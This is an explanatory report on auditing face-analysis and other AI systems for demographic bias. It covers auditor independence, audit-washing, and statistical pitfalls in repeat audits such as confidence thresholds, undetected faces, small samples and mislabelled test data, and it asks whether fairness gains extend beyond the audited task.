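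Evidence from other kinds of audit suggests that auditors are more accurate when they are independent of the firms they inspect. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. Car owners who can choose an emissions tester tend to choose a lenient one. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. These results concern the accuracy of audits, so they bear only indirectly on whether audited firms improve, but a firm is less likely to fix faults that its auditor overlooks.

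The biggest difference between AI auditing and auditing in the other fields is access to information. Every audit system in the comparison gave auditors some route to confidential information, while outside auditors of AI often have to rely on what they can collect from public interfaces. Some have faced legal threats for doing so. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered ads. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness of AI auditing. They argue that trade secrecy doesn't justify denying access, because an auditor can test a company's model through a controlled interface without taking a copy.

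Standards help auditors reach consistent judgements. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more consistent. But overly detailed rules can encourage inspectors to tick boxes instead of thinking. The authors acknowledge that they selected their evidence from many fields and did not study how the conditions interact. For example, access may be of little use to an auditor who depends on the company for work.

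Finally, someone has to act on the findings. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the organisation did not make. Of the 43 who answered a question about what they lacked, 28 said the organisation had not committed to addressing problems within a set time. Several interviewees described companies that preferred not to look for problems, because they would have to fix what they found or because knowing about discrimination might expose them to lawsuits.

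The 80% figure is less bad than it sounds, because it would include an auditor who saw nine out of ten recommendations carried out. Only 11 of the 56 auditors who answered the survey described themselves as third-party in the narrow sense, meaning they had no contract with the company, so the answers mostly reflect other kinds of auditing. The answers still show that even invited auditors and company staff often cannot get a fault repaired.

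Birhane and colleagues put some of the responsibility on auditors. They write that academics tend to treat publication as the goal and seldom demand specific changes when they report their findings. "Accountability" appeared in only 14% of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms, while some form of "bias" appeared in 32.5%. Word counts are a rough measure of intent, but these fit their wider observation that journalists, campaigners and lawyers, who usually plan for what happens after the findings come out, achieved more than academics did.

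### How an audit can give false assurance

Many of the same researchers warn about audit-washing, in which an audit makes an unchanged system look acceptable. Even if nobody falsifies a result, an audit could reassure a regulator who would otherwise have investigated, and the people the system treats badly may then be worse off than if nobody had audited it.

*Fairness Audits as Theater*, an essay on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, points out that common definitions of fairness conflict mathematically. A system generally cannot satisfy all of them, so someone has to choose which to measure. An auditing firm that depends on its client's fees has a reason to choose measures on which the client does well. The client can then cite the audit in court, in its marketing and to its own staff, but nothing obliges it to fix the faults the audit found. The essay's argument applies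 most clearly to commissioned audits, because a journalist whom the company never hired has no such reason to favor it.

A vague standard can have the same effect. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examines a 2020 American standard for testing software that crime laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. The standard's writers wanted laboratories to find where the software fails and restrict its use accordingly. Angela Jin and her co-authors studied five published test reports and judged that all could count as compliant, yet none set limits based on observed failures. The standard's requirements were to "address" and "consider" various matters, which laboratories could do with little or no testing. In one criminal case, a court counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's output as evidence. These were not third-party audits, because the laboratories were testing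 software for their own use, but the same wording would have given outside auditors the same latitude.

A sound test can also lend credibility to a system with the wrong purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, call this "bias laundering". Their main example is a health care algorithm that predicted how much patients would cost, although hospitals wanted to know how much care patients needed. An auditor who checked only whether its cost predictions were accurate could have approved it. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to also ask who set the system's objective, who controls it, who gains or suffers from its errors, and how people can challenge its decisions. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) goes further and argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship"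 with what happens to people, which would make any fairness score a poor guide to harm.

Making audits compulsory does not remove these problems. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compared the resulting reports and found large inconsistencies in how auditors worked and what they concluded, and no methods that could properly assess complex algorithms. Brundage and colleagues propose some remedies in their plan for auditing the developers of the most advanced AI. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

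### Better technology and market demand

Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, are less alarmed. They wrote *The Critics Were Wrong* in early 2020, after NIST tested nearly 200 face recognition algorithms. NIST reported that most of the algorithms performed differently across demographic groups, but McLaughlin and Castro looked at the most accurate ones and found very small differences in most comparisons. They consider the best algorithms a fairer guide to what governments should be using, because anyone can submit an algorithm to NIST, including small research groups with nothing on sale.

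They also object to reporting gaps as ratios. At one setting, an algorithm from the Silicon Valley firm Camvi wrongly matched photographs of different American Indian women 13 times as often as photographs of different white men, but the rate for the women was still barely more than one in 10,000 comparisons. They also estimated how many errors a leading algorithm would have made in the roughly 25,000 searches that police in the San Diego area ran in 2018. If half the people had been in the police database, and the photographs had been as good as NIST's, it would have made about 13 false matches and missed about 33 people. That estimate does not break down the errors by group.

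The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021) attributes the spread of face recognition to massive improvements in performance, which implies that vendors have a commercial reason to keep reducing errors. The paper, published by a trade group, reports accuracy above 99.7% for many leading products, and above 97.25% for the top 100 algorithms even on the group each served worst. But high accuracy for every group can still leave a large relative gap between groups, since an error rate of 2.75% is about nine times one of 0.3%.

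The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* objects, as Amazon did, that Gender Shades tested only gender classification. This limit also makes it harder to credit the study with later progress in face matching.

Demographic gaps and overall errors can also fall together. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, both were falling among the newest age-estimation algorithms that developers had submitted to NIST. One would expect this if general progress in the technology were causing most of the improvement.

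None of these writers claims that audits had no effect. Showing that would also require evidence that vendors would have improved as fast without public criticism, and neither ITIF nor the Security Industry Association offers any. NIST's tests came after Gender Shades had made bias in face analysis a public issue, so small gaps in late 2019 could reflect ordinary competition, a response to that criticism or some of each. The writers also had a policy aim. ITIF opposed bans on face recognition, as did the members of another trade group, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report*. That interest may explain why they emphasised the best algorithms, but it doesn't make their figures wrong.

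### Where the views agree and where they conflict

Raji and Buolamwini helped to write leading arguments for public comparison, for the importance of scope and for stronger conditions, and these arguments are compatible. A well-publicised audit can shrink the gap it measures and leave other faults unchanged. It can also be hard to repeat elsewhere, because few auditors have a product that is so easy to test or a story that the press wants so much. Choosing an audit's scope involves a compromise, because Birhane and colleagues found that specific audits had more impact, since companies find precise demands harder to avoid, but they warn that too narrow an audit can hide the wider causes of a problem.

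Competition and auditing are also hard to separate, because buyers can reward a fairer product only if somebody measures fairness and publishes the result. In Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, the vendor Idemia says NIST's tests showed its algorithm was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competing ones. An advocate of public comparison would see this as rivalry on a shared test, an industry group would see it as the market rewarding a good product, and both descriptions fit. When NIST published later results, Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that bias had fallen "as algorithm developers focus their efforts", but that wording doesn't explain why the developers had started to focus on it.

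ITIF's proposals also overlap with those of the audit researchers. McLaughlin and Castro want developers to use more diverse data and the government to set accuracy standards for the systems it deploys. Someone would have to test products against those standards.

Evidence can help settle the disagreement about what would have happened without the audits. If general technical progress explains the gains, unaudited products and tasks should have improved about as much as audited ones. If publicity and rivalry explain the gains, the companies named in audits should be ahead of those not named. If access and enforcement matter most, audits with similar findings should have led to very different results, depending on who could make the company act.

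The views also differ on how long gains last and whether legal intervention is needed. Supporters have not taken an explicit position on every question, so some of these predictions are inferences from the views' premises.

| Disputed question | Public comparison works | Companies fix what auditors test | Audits need access, independence and consequences | Technology and markets drive progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
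| Are the gains real? | Yes. Products make far fewer mistakes on the worst-served group. | Yes on the audited task, unless companies tune their products to a known benchmark. | Sometimes. A favourable report can accompany an unchanged system. | Yes. Errors fall for most groups as overall accuracy rises. |
| Do they spread? | Among named rivals and to the apps that use their software. Unnamed companies lag. | Little. Other tasks, groups and companies see few benefits. | Only as far as the audit's scope and the power to enforce its findings reach. | Widely, including to products that nobody audited. |
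| Did audits cause them? | Largely, through publicity and rivalry. | Yes for the audited task, but not for much else. | Only where someone could make the company act. | Mostly not. Audits record progress that was already under way. |
| Do they last? | Probably, while auditors repeat the test and the public pays attention. | Not reliably. Tests go out of date and companies learn them. | Only with repeated audits and follow-up. | Yes, as long as buyers keep demanding accuracy. |
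| Is legal force needed? | Not to prompt a first round of fixes. | Not for narrow fixes, and the law should not treat a pass as proof of safety. | Usually, to secure access, independence and repairs. | Not bans, though governments should set accuracy standards for systems they use. |

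## Are the measured gains real?

A lower error rate in the second round of an audit may reflect better software, a different counting method, or a first score that was high by chance. The Gender Shades figures are useful for checking this because two of the published numbers for the same company differ widely.

### Two error rates for IBM's new software

IBM reported that its new software had a 3.46% error rate in classifying the gender of darker-skinned women, counting only answers with a confidence above 99%. The auditors measured 16.97% in August 2018, counting whichever gender scored higher, however small the margin. Compared with the 2017 result, IBM's figure implies a tenfold improvement and the auditors' figure implies a twofold one.

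Excluding low-confidence answers can sharply lower the measured error rate without any change to the software, as an invented example shows. In August the software misclassified 46 of the benchmark's 271 darker-skinned women, or 17%. Suppose that 69 of the 271 answers had a confidence of 99% or less, and that 39 of those were wrong. Excluding them leaves 202 answers with 7 mistakes, an error rate of 3.5%.

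IBM also used its own imitation of the benchmark, so the published results don't show how much of the difference came from the threshold and how much from the pictures.

A vendor can reasonably test with a high confidence threshold if its customers use one too. A passport office, for example, could accept only confident answers and send the other photographs to a clerk. But the vendor should then also publish the share of each group that gets no usable answer, because these shares may differ. IBM's 2017 software was least confident about darker-skinned women. The threshold also has to be the same in both rounds of testing. IBM's "nearly tenfold" improvement compares a 2017 figure without a threshold to a 2018 figure with one.

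Amazon's reply to the auditors has a similar problem. In Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*, Amazon's Matt Wood said the company had tested its latest version on parliamentary portraits and a million other images, and had found "exactly zero false positive matches" at a 99% threshold. This test measured face matching, not gender classification. The matching result is also hard to interpret alone, because a higher threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones.

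Buolamwini and Gebru point out that Microsoft's and Megvii's products returned only "male" or "female", so the vendor had already set the threshold for each answer, and customers couldn't see it. A vendor could lower the error rate for women just by lowering the threshold for "female", but the software would then misclassify more men. This can't explain the 2018 results, because all three companies' error rates for men also fell.

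### Faces that the software never found

The auditors' error rates also leave out faces that the software failed to detect. If a new version missed the faces that the old one had misclassified, the error rate would fall even though the software classified no more faces correctly.

The faces that software misses can differ systematically from those it detects. In *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested software from IBM and SightEngine on computer-generated faces, and the undetected faces had darker skin tones.

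Even a few missed faces can matter when the error rate is low. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) reports that Microsoft's and Megvii's software missed about 0.5% of another set of generated faces. At that rate, the software would miss about six people on the parliamentary benchmark. If all six were darker-skinned women, counting them as mistakes would raise that group's error rate by 2.2 percentage points, more than the 1.52% that the auditors measured for Microsoft.

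Microsoft's software appears to have failed to find seven or eight of the 271 women. No whole number of mistakes among 271 women gives an error rate of 1.52%, since four would be 1.48% and five would be 1.85%. Four mistakes among 263 or 264 women would give that rate. Counting the women it didn't find as mistakes raises the error rate to just over 4%.

A second team, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), found a similar figure in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* They tested Microsoft's software on the same benchmark and measured an error rate of 4.1% for darker-skinned women. In their main test, on mugshot-style photographs, they counted as mistakes any faces the software did not classify, and they may have done the same on the benchmark. The match could also be a coincidence, because Microsoft may have changed its software in the meantime.

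Either way, 4% is far below the 20.8% of 2017, so Microsoft's gain holds under the stricter way of counting. The small gap between groups is less certain. Qiu and colleagues measured an error rate of 6.6% for darker-skinned men and zero for lighter-skinned men. The repeat audit had found a gap of only 1.52 points between groups. In 2018 the software made only about six mistakes on the whole benchmark, four of them on darker-skinned women, so it can't have misclassified more than a few of the 318 darker-skinned men. Undetected faces are one possible reason for the difference.

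Leaving out missing answers can also make a product look more biased. In the main test by Qiu and colleagues, Microsoft's software gave no answer for 72 of about 127,000 photographs, and 67 of the 72 showed men. Of the software's 73 errors on white men, 32 were non-answers. Leaving those out would have cut the error rate for white men by almost half and slightly widened the gap between them and Black women.

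The same study provides evidence that the benchmark had not become easier. Qiu and colleagues trained a classifier without using the parliamentary portraits, and it misclassified 19.6% of the darker-skinned women, about as many as Microsoft's software had in 2017. Amazon's software misclassified 3.3% of them, down from 31.37% in 2018. But the researchers warn that companies may have trained their products on the portraits by then.

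### How much could be luck

IBM's software misclassified 94 of the benchmark's 271 darker-skinned women in 2017 and 46 in 2018. These counts are mainly useful as a guide to how the software treats other darker-skinned women in similar photographs, and a different set of 271 portraits would have produced somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying error rate that allows for this chance variation.

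The usual rough method starts with the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured error rate and n is the number of people. For IBM in 2018, that is √(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 271), or about 2.3 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, from 12.5% to 21.4%. This method works badly when there are very few mistakes, as with Microsoft's four, so the table uses a refinement called the Wilson interval. For simplicity, the table's figures assume that every product classified all 271 women.

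| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | 95% interval | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 29.3–40.5% | 16.97% | 13.0–21.9% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 16.4–26.0% | 1.52% | 0.6–3.8% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 29.1–40.3% | 4.1% | 2.3–7.2% |
| Kairos | not tested | | 22.50% | 17.9–27.8% |
| Amazon | not tested | | 31.37% | 26.1–37.1% |

The improvement for darker-skinned women is much too large to be sampling noise at any of the three companies. Even IBM's, the smallest, is nearly five standard errors. The change for lighter-skinned men was at most 0.3 points, or one man out of 385, so it could be noise.

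Several of the rankings are unreliable. In 2017 IBM's software did worse than Face++ by 0.2 points, equivalent to about half a person in the test sample. In 2018 Microsoft led Face++ by 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about 2.8. IBM led Kairos by 5.5 points, with a margin of 6.7, so IBM, which the first audit had named, was not clearly ahead of Kairos, which it had not. IBM's 14.4-point lead over Amazon was well outside the margin of error.

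These intervals account only for chance, and no formula corrects for the fact that members of parliament who sat for official portraits are not a random sample of darker-skinned women.

Chance affects the results much more in smaller groups. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on lighter-skinned women in the South African part of the benchmark, but the published percentages imply that there were only about 27 of them. When a test of n people produces no mistakes, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the true error rate at about 3/n, or 11% here.

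Small groups also make the gap look bigger than it is. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which a model has the same 50% rate for two groups, so the true gap is zero. An auditor who tests 25 people from one group and 100 from the other will measure an average gap of 8.9 points. With 500 and 2,000 people, the average is 2.0 points. Chance differences don't cancel out, because a difference in either direction counts as a gap. An auditor who used a bigger test set in the second round could therefore report a smaller gap even if the software had not changed.

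### Many comparisons and unlucky first scores

The repeat audit compared three products on four groups of people, making twelve comparisons. If nothing had changed and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%, assuming the comparisons were independent. The same problem affects the ranking of five companies, which involves ten pairs. Amazon's error rate was 8.9 points above Kairos's, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in fifty for a single pair but is only suggestive when there are ten pairs.

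Regression to the mean can also mislead auditors who follow up on the worst performers. If twenty products all have a true error rate of 20% for darker-skinned women, and an auditor tests each on 250 photographs, the highest measured rate will typically be about 25%, purely by chance. If the auditor names that product and tests it again on fresh photographs, its measured rate will probably be about 20%, and the audit will seem to have worked.

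Regression to the mean is not a serious problem for Gender Shades. Buolamwini and Gebru chose their three companies for reasons such as market share, and the second round retested all three on the same portraits, where unchanged software would be expected to repeat its mistakes. Regression could still explain a little of the headline result, which concerns the group with the worst scores in 2017. But it would account for only a few percentage points, and the error rates for that group fell by 18 to 30.

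### Comparing two versions case by case

An auditor can learn more by running the old and new versions on the same cases and counting how many the update fixed and how many it broke. Cases that both versions got right, or both got wrong, provide no evidence about whether the update helped. If the update made no real difference, the numbers of fixed and broken cases should be about equal.

After the update, IBM's system made 46 mistakes on darker-skinned women, down from 94. The update may have fixed 48 cases and broken none, or, at the other extreme, it may have fixed all 94 and made 46 new mistakes. Even in the second scenario, chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in a thousand times, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement whatever happened to individual cases. The difference would still matter to the women concerned, because the second scenario would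 help 94 of them but misclassify 46 whom the old version had classified correctly.

Comparing two products' errors case by case can also show which is more accurate when their error totals can't. In 2018 Microsoft's software misclassified about 4 darker-skinned women and Face++ about 11. If Microsoft's 4 were all among the 11, Face++ alone misclassified seven women and Microsoft alone misclassified none. If the products were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 64. If they had no errors in common, the split would be 11 to 4, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

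Outsiders often can't run the old version of a system once a company has replaced it, so they need to save its answer for every case as well as the totals. The 2017 outputs that the Algorithmic Justice League released are useful for comparing versions only alongside a later product's answers on the same portraits.

Even a paired test can give the wrong answer about an error gap. Ceross and Zhu simulated models that developers kept updating over ten periods, and compared each with its original, frozen version on the same fresh cases to test whether updating had changed the average gap between two groups. Because they had built the simulation, they knew the true answer to a close approximation and could mark each audit as right or wrong. The possible results were that the gap had fallen by more than half a percentage point, risen by more than that, or changed by less, or that the evidence was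 inconclusive.

One set of 2,000 simulated audits measured the true-positive rate, which is the share of people who get a positive answer among those who should. Each audit used 1,250 cases per period, or 12,500 in all. Ceross and Zhu calculated the confidence intervals in three ways. The "percentile" method redraws the audit's own data at random 10,000 times, recalculates the result each time and takes the middle 95% of results. The "basic" method flips that interval around the original estimate, which moves it without changing its width. The third is a version of the basic method with smaller random draws.

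| Method | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive | Wrong, as a share of firm conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% |
| Basic, smaller draws | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 11.2% |

The most cautious method was inconclusive 96% of the time. The others reached more correct conclusions from the same data, but also many more wrong ones. Of the 64 mistakes in the bottom row, 20 were false reports that the gap had narrowed. In eight of those 20, the gap had widened by more than half a point. One audit estimated that the gap had fallen by 1.9 points when it had grown by 2.1. A second set of simulations, with a different pattern of population change, produced the same trade-off.

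Averaging over more periods doesn't necessarily help, because it narrows the interval without removing the bias from small samples. In another of their examples, updating widened the gap by 5 points, but the expected estimate was only about 3 points because small samples inflated the measured gap more for the frozen model. The percentile interval contained the true value in only 12% of audits, although 58% still correctly showed that the gap had grown.

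These were simple simulated models, and the exact percentages won't apply to commercial products. The changes were also much smaller than those in Gender Shades. But as products improve, their remaining gaps will often be only a few percentage points, and an audit with a thousand cases may be too small to show whether an update narrowed them.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of this assumes that the auditor knows the right answers. In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) tested speech recognition software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on recordings of 112 students in India who spoke English as a second language. They hired freelancers to transcribe the recordings and scored the software against those transcripts. The software appeared to do much worse on rural students than on urban ones.

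The error was in the transcripts. The rural students made more grammatical mistakes, and the transcribers, who came from cities, fixed them despite instructions not to. Suppose a student says "she go to market" and the transcriber writes "she goes to the market". Software that correctly outputs "she go to market" is then scored as having one word wrong and one missing out of five, an error rate of 40%. When the researchers corrected the transcripts, the gap between rural and urban students disappeared. If they had published a first round with the raw transcripts and a second with the corrected ones, all three companies would have appeared to remove a bias that never existed.

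As products get better, wrong labels can account for a larger share of their measured errors. Two wrong labels would hardly have mattered when Microsoft's software misclassified 56 women, but they could account for half of its four mistakes in 2018. Auditors can find suspect labels by checking the cases that several independent products get "wrong". Qiu and colleagues found 792 photographs where all three of their classifiers contradicted the recorded gender. They had already removed some mislabelled pictures, and from the examples they printed, they suspected that unusual hair length and poor exposure had misled the software.

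An auditor can't settle every dispute about labels by looking up the correct answer. The Gender Shades labels record whether the labellers perceived a person as a man or a woman, and the person might disagree. Mishra and Gorana describe label quality as a question of values and money, since somebody has to decide whose version counts and careful checking is expensive. When labels are disputed, an auditor can publish the scores under each version so that readers can see whether the gain depends on which labels are used.

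### What a repeat audit should hold fixed and report

A repeat audit should keep the same cases, labels, groups and confidence threshold, and treat missing answers the same way. An auditor may have a good reason to change one of these, such as correcting bad labels or replacing photographs that companies may have trained on. The auditor should then rescore the first round's saved answers with the corrected labels, or run both the old and new versions of the software on the new photographs. If the old version is no longer available, the auditor can keep some of the old photographs in the test and report their results separately.

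The weight given to each case also has to stay the same. Ceross and Zhu tested updated and frozen models on US census employment records, comparing how often each model wrongly gave Black and white people a positive prediction. When every record counted equally, updating appeared to narrow the gap between the groups by 0.69 points. When each record counted according to the number of people it represented, updating appeared to widen the gap by 0.53 points, even though the predictions were the same. The error rate for Black people rose under both methods, so even the apparent narrowing did not help them.

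Ceross and Zhu recommend that auditors report the following:

- what they compared, including the versions, the periods, the population and the weights
- how they chose and labelled the cases, how many there were in each group, and how often the two versions agreed and disagreed
- the estimate and its interval, with the reasons for trusting the method behind it
- the smallest change that would matter, which they should fix before seeing the results, and the rule for reaching a verdict
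- each group's error rates before and after the update

For face analysis, auditors should also report the number of undetected faces in each group and the confidence threshold. Ceross and Zhu also insist that auditors must be free to end an audit without a verdict, and that a company should not present an inconclusive result as evidence that its product has no problem. They have not yet tried their checklist in a real audit.

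## Do gains extend beyond what was audited?

A carefully repeated audit can show that a product improved on the auditors' test. In ordinary use, the same software may have to classify blurry pictures or kinds of faces that the auditors did not include, or estimate age instead of gender. Products from the companies named in the Gender Shades audits did well on some tests of these other uses and badly on others.

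### Gender and age on the same photographs

For *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019. Their benchmark, CelebSET, has 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, with ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each. The celebrities are 20 Black women, 20 Black men, 20 white women and 20 white men. The Gender Shades audits had already published gender classification scores for Microsoft and Amazon, but not for Clarifai.

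On gender classification, the error gaps were 0.25 and 0.50 percentage points for the two companies already audited, and 19.10 for Clarifai. Each group had 400 photographs, so a gap of 0.25 points equals one photograph. On age estimation, which the earlier audits had not covered, the gap was 29.47 points for Microsoft and 29.10 for Amazon.

One would expect this pattern if companies had fixed the task that auditors publicised and neglected the related one. Comparing the two tasks on the same photographs also rules out some other explanations. For example, poor photographs of Black celebrities should have worsened performance on both tasks.

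But classifying gender is easier than estimating age, because a gender classifier only has to choose between two answers, while an age estimator has to come within a few years of the truth. When software gets nearly everyone right on an easy task, the gap between groups can't be large. Microsoft and Amazon might therefore have had the same pattern of gaps even if nobody had audited them.

There was also no earlier CelebSET round, so we can't tell whether performance on the unaudited task improved too. Microsoft's gap on age might have been 50 points in 2017, which would mean a large improvement, or it might have been 10 points and grown.

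Celebrities are also unusual test subjects. Academic developers generally train face recognition on pictures of public figures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, and one such collection has ten million images of about 100,000 people. If companies do the same, their software may have been trained on pictures of some of these celebrities. Each group also has only 20 people, so one person whose age the software always gets wrong changes the group's score by five points.

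### The same celebrities again

A second test on the same photographs partly makes up for the missing history. *Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021) retested Microsoft and Amazon on CelebSET and added Megvii's Face++. Accuracy on gender had barely changed, falling 0.25 points for Amazon and 0.63 for Microsoft. Both companies still classified at least 99% of the photographs correctly, with gaps of one point.

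Age estimation accuracy fell by 17.46 points for Amazon and 21.22 for Microsoft. If companies fixed whatever auditors tested, it should have started to improve after *Saving Face* publicised the age gaps in 2020. The companies may have felt too little pressure from the paper, or they may have needed more time.

Some of the drop may also come from the scoring. Jaiswal and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was within four years of the person's age, and they don't say whether the 2019 team used the same rule. Amazon's software returns an age range, so they used the midpoint. If the software estimates that a 33-year-old is between 20 and 36, the midpoint is 28 and the answer counts as wrong, although the range includes the right age.

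The age gaps were smaller than in 2019, at 16 points for Microsoft and 19.25 for Amazon. This is hardly an improvement, because overall accuracy had fallen sharply, and it had fallen most for the groups that the software had served best.

Smile detection, which neither Gender Shades audit covered, became 12.94 points more accurate at Microsoft and 5.54 points less accurate at Amazon. Microsoft's improvement counts against the claim that companies improve only the tasks a famous audit scored. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that fixing one task may have made another worse, but they acknowledge that outsiders can't check this without access to the systems' internals.

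### Overfitting to the audit

A company can also improve its software's performance on the audited task only for photographs like the auditors' own. The crudest way is to train the software on the test photographs, so that it learns the answers for those people. Raji and Buolamwini tried to prevent this by not sharing the parliamentary portraits with companies between the two Gender Shades rounds.

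Keeping the files private gave limited protection, because companies could build their own copy from the published description, as IBM did. If a company's engineers use such a copy to choose between ten versions of their software, they will pick the one that does best on well-lit official portraits of people from Senegal, Finland and the other four countries. That version may be no better than the others on a Brazilian teenager's selfie.

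An auditor can check whether a company has overfitted its product to the audit by testing the product on different people in different kinds of photographs. A much higher error rate would mean either that the company has overfitted or that the new photographs are harder. Comparing several products on the new photographs helps distinguish the two, since harder photographs should raise the error rate for all of them.

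NIST reduces the risk of overfitting by keeping its photographs private and running the companies' algorithms itself. The Federation of American Scientists considers overfitting especially unlikely in those tests because the photo collection is so large and companies can't see it.

### Other faces, other countries

*Two-Face* also covered several other sets of photographs. The Chicago Face Database has 597 high-resolution portraits of Americans, all taken in the same lighting, and a later extension adds 142 people from Delhi. The researchers sampled 7,000 pictures from FairFace, which consists of lower-quality Flickr photographs with varied lighting and angles.

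A later audit, *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024), used website photographs of 6,579 cricketers. It classed Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa as the Global North, and India, Bangladesh, Pakistan and the West Indies as the Global South.

The table gives each product's gap in gender classification accuracy on unaltered photographs, in percentage points.

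| Photographs | Groups compared | Microsoft | Amazon | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebSET | 4, by race and gender | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Chicago portraits | 8, by ethnicity and gender | 0.96 | 7.69 | 21.25 |
| Delhi portraits | Men and women | 0 | 3.85 | 19.23 |
| FairFace | 14, by ethnicity and gender | 20.2 | 10.0 | 15.8 |
| Cricketers, Global North | Men and women | 2.98 | 3.58 | 9.65 |
| Cricketers, Global South | Men and women | 10.58 | 16.70 | 38.51 |

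Rows with more groups tend to show larger gaps by chance, so the most useful comparisons are between products in the same row.

Microsoft's improvement extended well beyond the parliamentary portraits. On the Chicago portraits, its gap is equivalent to one mistake among the 104 Black women. Amazon's gap is equivalent to eight mistakes. That is far below its 31.37% error rate for darker-skinned women in 2018, although that rate was measured on different photographs.

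Face++ had looked like one of the repeat audit's great successes, misclassifying only 4.1% of darker-skinned women. On the Chicago portraits, it misclassified more than a fifth of Black women. These portraits can't have been very hard, since Microsoft's software classified nearly all of them correctly. Megvii may have overfitted Face++ to official portraits, or a later version may have been worse than the one the auditors tested in 2018. Retesting Face++ on the parliamentary portraits in 2021 would have helped show which explanation was right.

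Face++ also did badly on Indian politicians, who are closer to the original subjects. In *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya*, Parsheera and Jain (2023) summarise their audit of four products on photographs of 32,184 candidates in Indian elections. Face++ misclassified 14.68% of the women, the highest rate of the four and much higher than its error rates for women of other nationalities in earlier audits with similar methods. Parsheera and Jain conclude that audit results from other countries don't carry over to India. Local vendors weren't necessarily better either, since FaceX, an Indian company, missed about as many faces as Microsoft, which missed more than a thousand.

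Undetected faces also explain Microsoft's poor result on FairFace. Its software found only 5,717 of the 7,000 faces and got about 80% of the full set right, so it must have correctly classified about 98% of the faces it found. Its accuracy was lowest for Black men. The repeat of the Gender Shades audit had left undetected faces out of its error rates, so a company could have scored well there without improving face detection.

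The cricketers were a harder test for all three products. Among the 369 women from the Global South, Microsoft's software misclassified about 43, Amazon's 66 and Megvii's 143. The products classified about 99% of the men correctly in both regions. Some of the difference between regions may come from the photographs, since players from different countries may pose, dress or wear make-up differently. Research on commercial gender classifiers has found that they rely more on make-up and the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks than on skin tone or hair length.

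Retraining a model on a few photographs can improve its accuracy on many others. Jaiswal and colleagues retrained Deepface, a free face-analysis model, on photographs of 32 of the cricketers, two men and two women from each country. They then tested it on 480 photographs they had left out of training. Accuracy for women from the Global South rose from 30% to 80%, while accuracy for men fell from 100% to between 93% and 97%. The retrained model was also more accurate on five other benchmarks. On the Delhi portraits, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank from 71 points to 8.

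Deepface started out far worse than the commercial products, so it had more room to improve. The experiment shows that training on a narrow set of pictures can produce a broader gain, but it tested only gender classification.

### Bad photographs and missing groups

Most of these tests used clear pictures. *Two-Face* also tested the CelebSET photographs with grain added in ordinary image-editing software, to imitate a social media filter. Microsoft's software then found only 683 of the 1,600 faces, and its gap on gender grew from 1 point to 36.25, with Black celebrities faring worst. Amazon's gap was just 1.75 points because its software failed on almost everyone, finding only 20 faces.

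A milder filter scattered nearby pixels to imitate a dirty or zoomed-in security camera. Most faces remained detectable, but the gaps still grew, to 5.5 points for Amazon, 6.5 for Microsoft and 17.5 for Face++. Real cameras may cause different errors from these artificial distortions, but a system with a tiny gap on clean pictures can evidently have a large one on poor pictures.

The group a system serves worst may also change with the task. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) tested software from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on degraded photographs. Errors were more common for older people, people with darker skin, people in dim light and people who looked masculine. A company that had worked only on its results for darker-skinned women could easily have missed the higher error rate for masculine-looking people.

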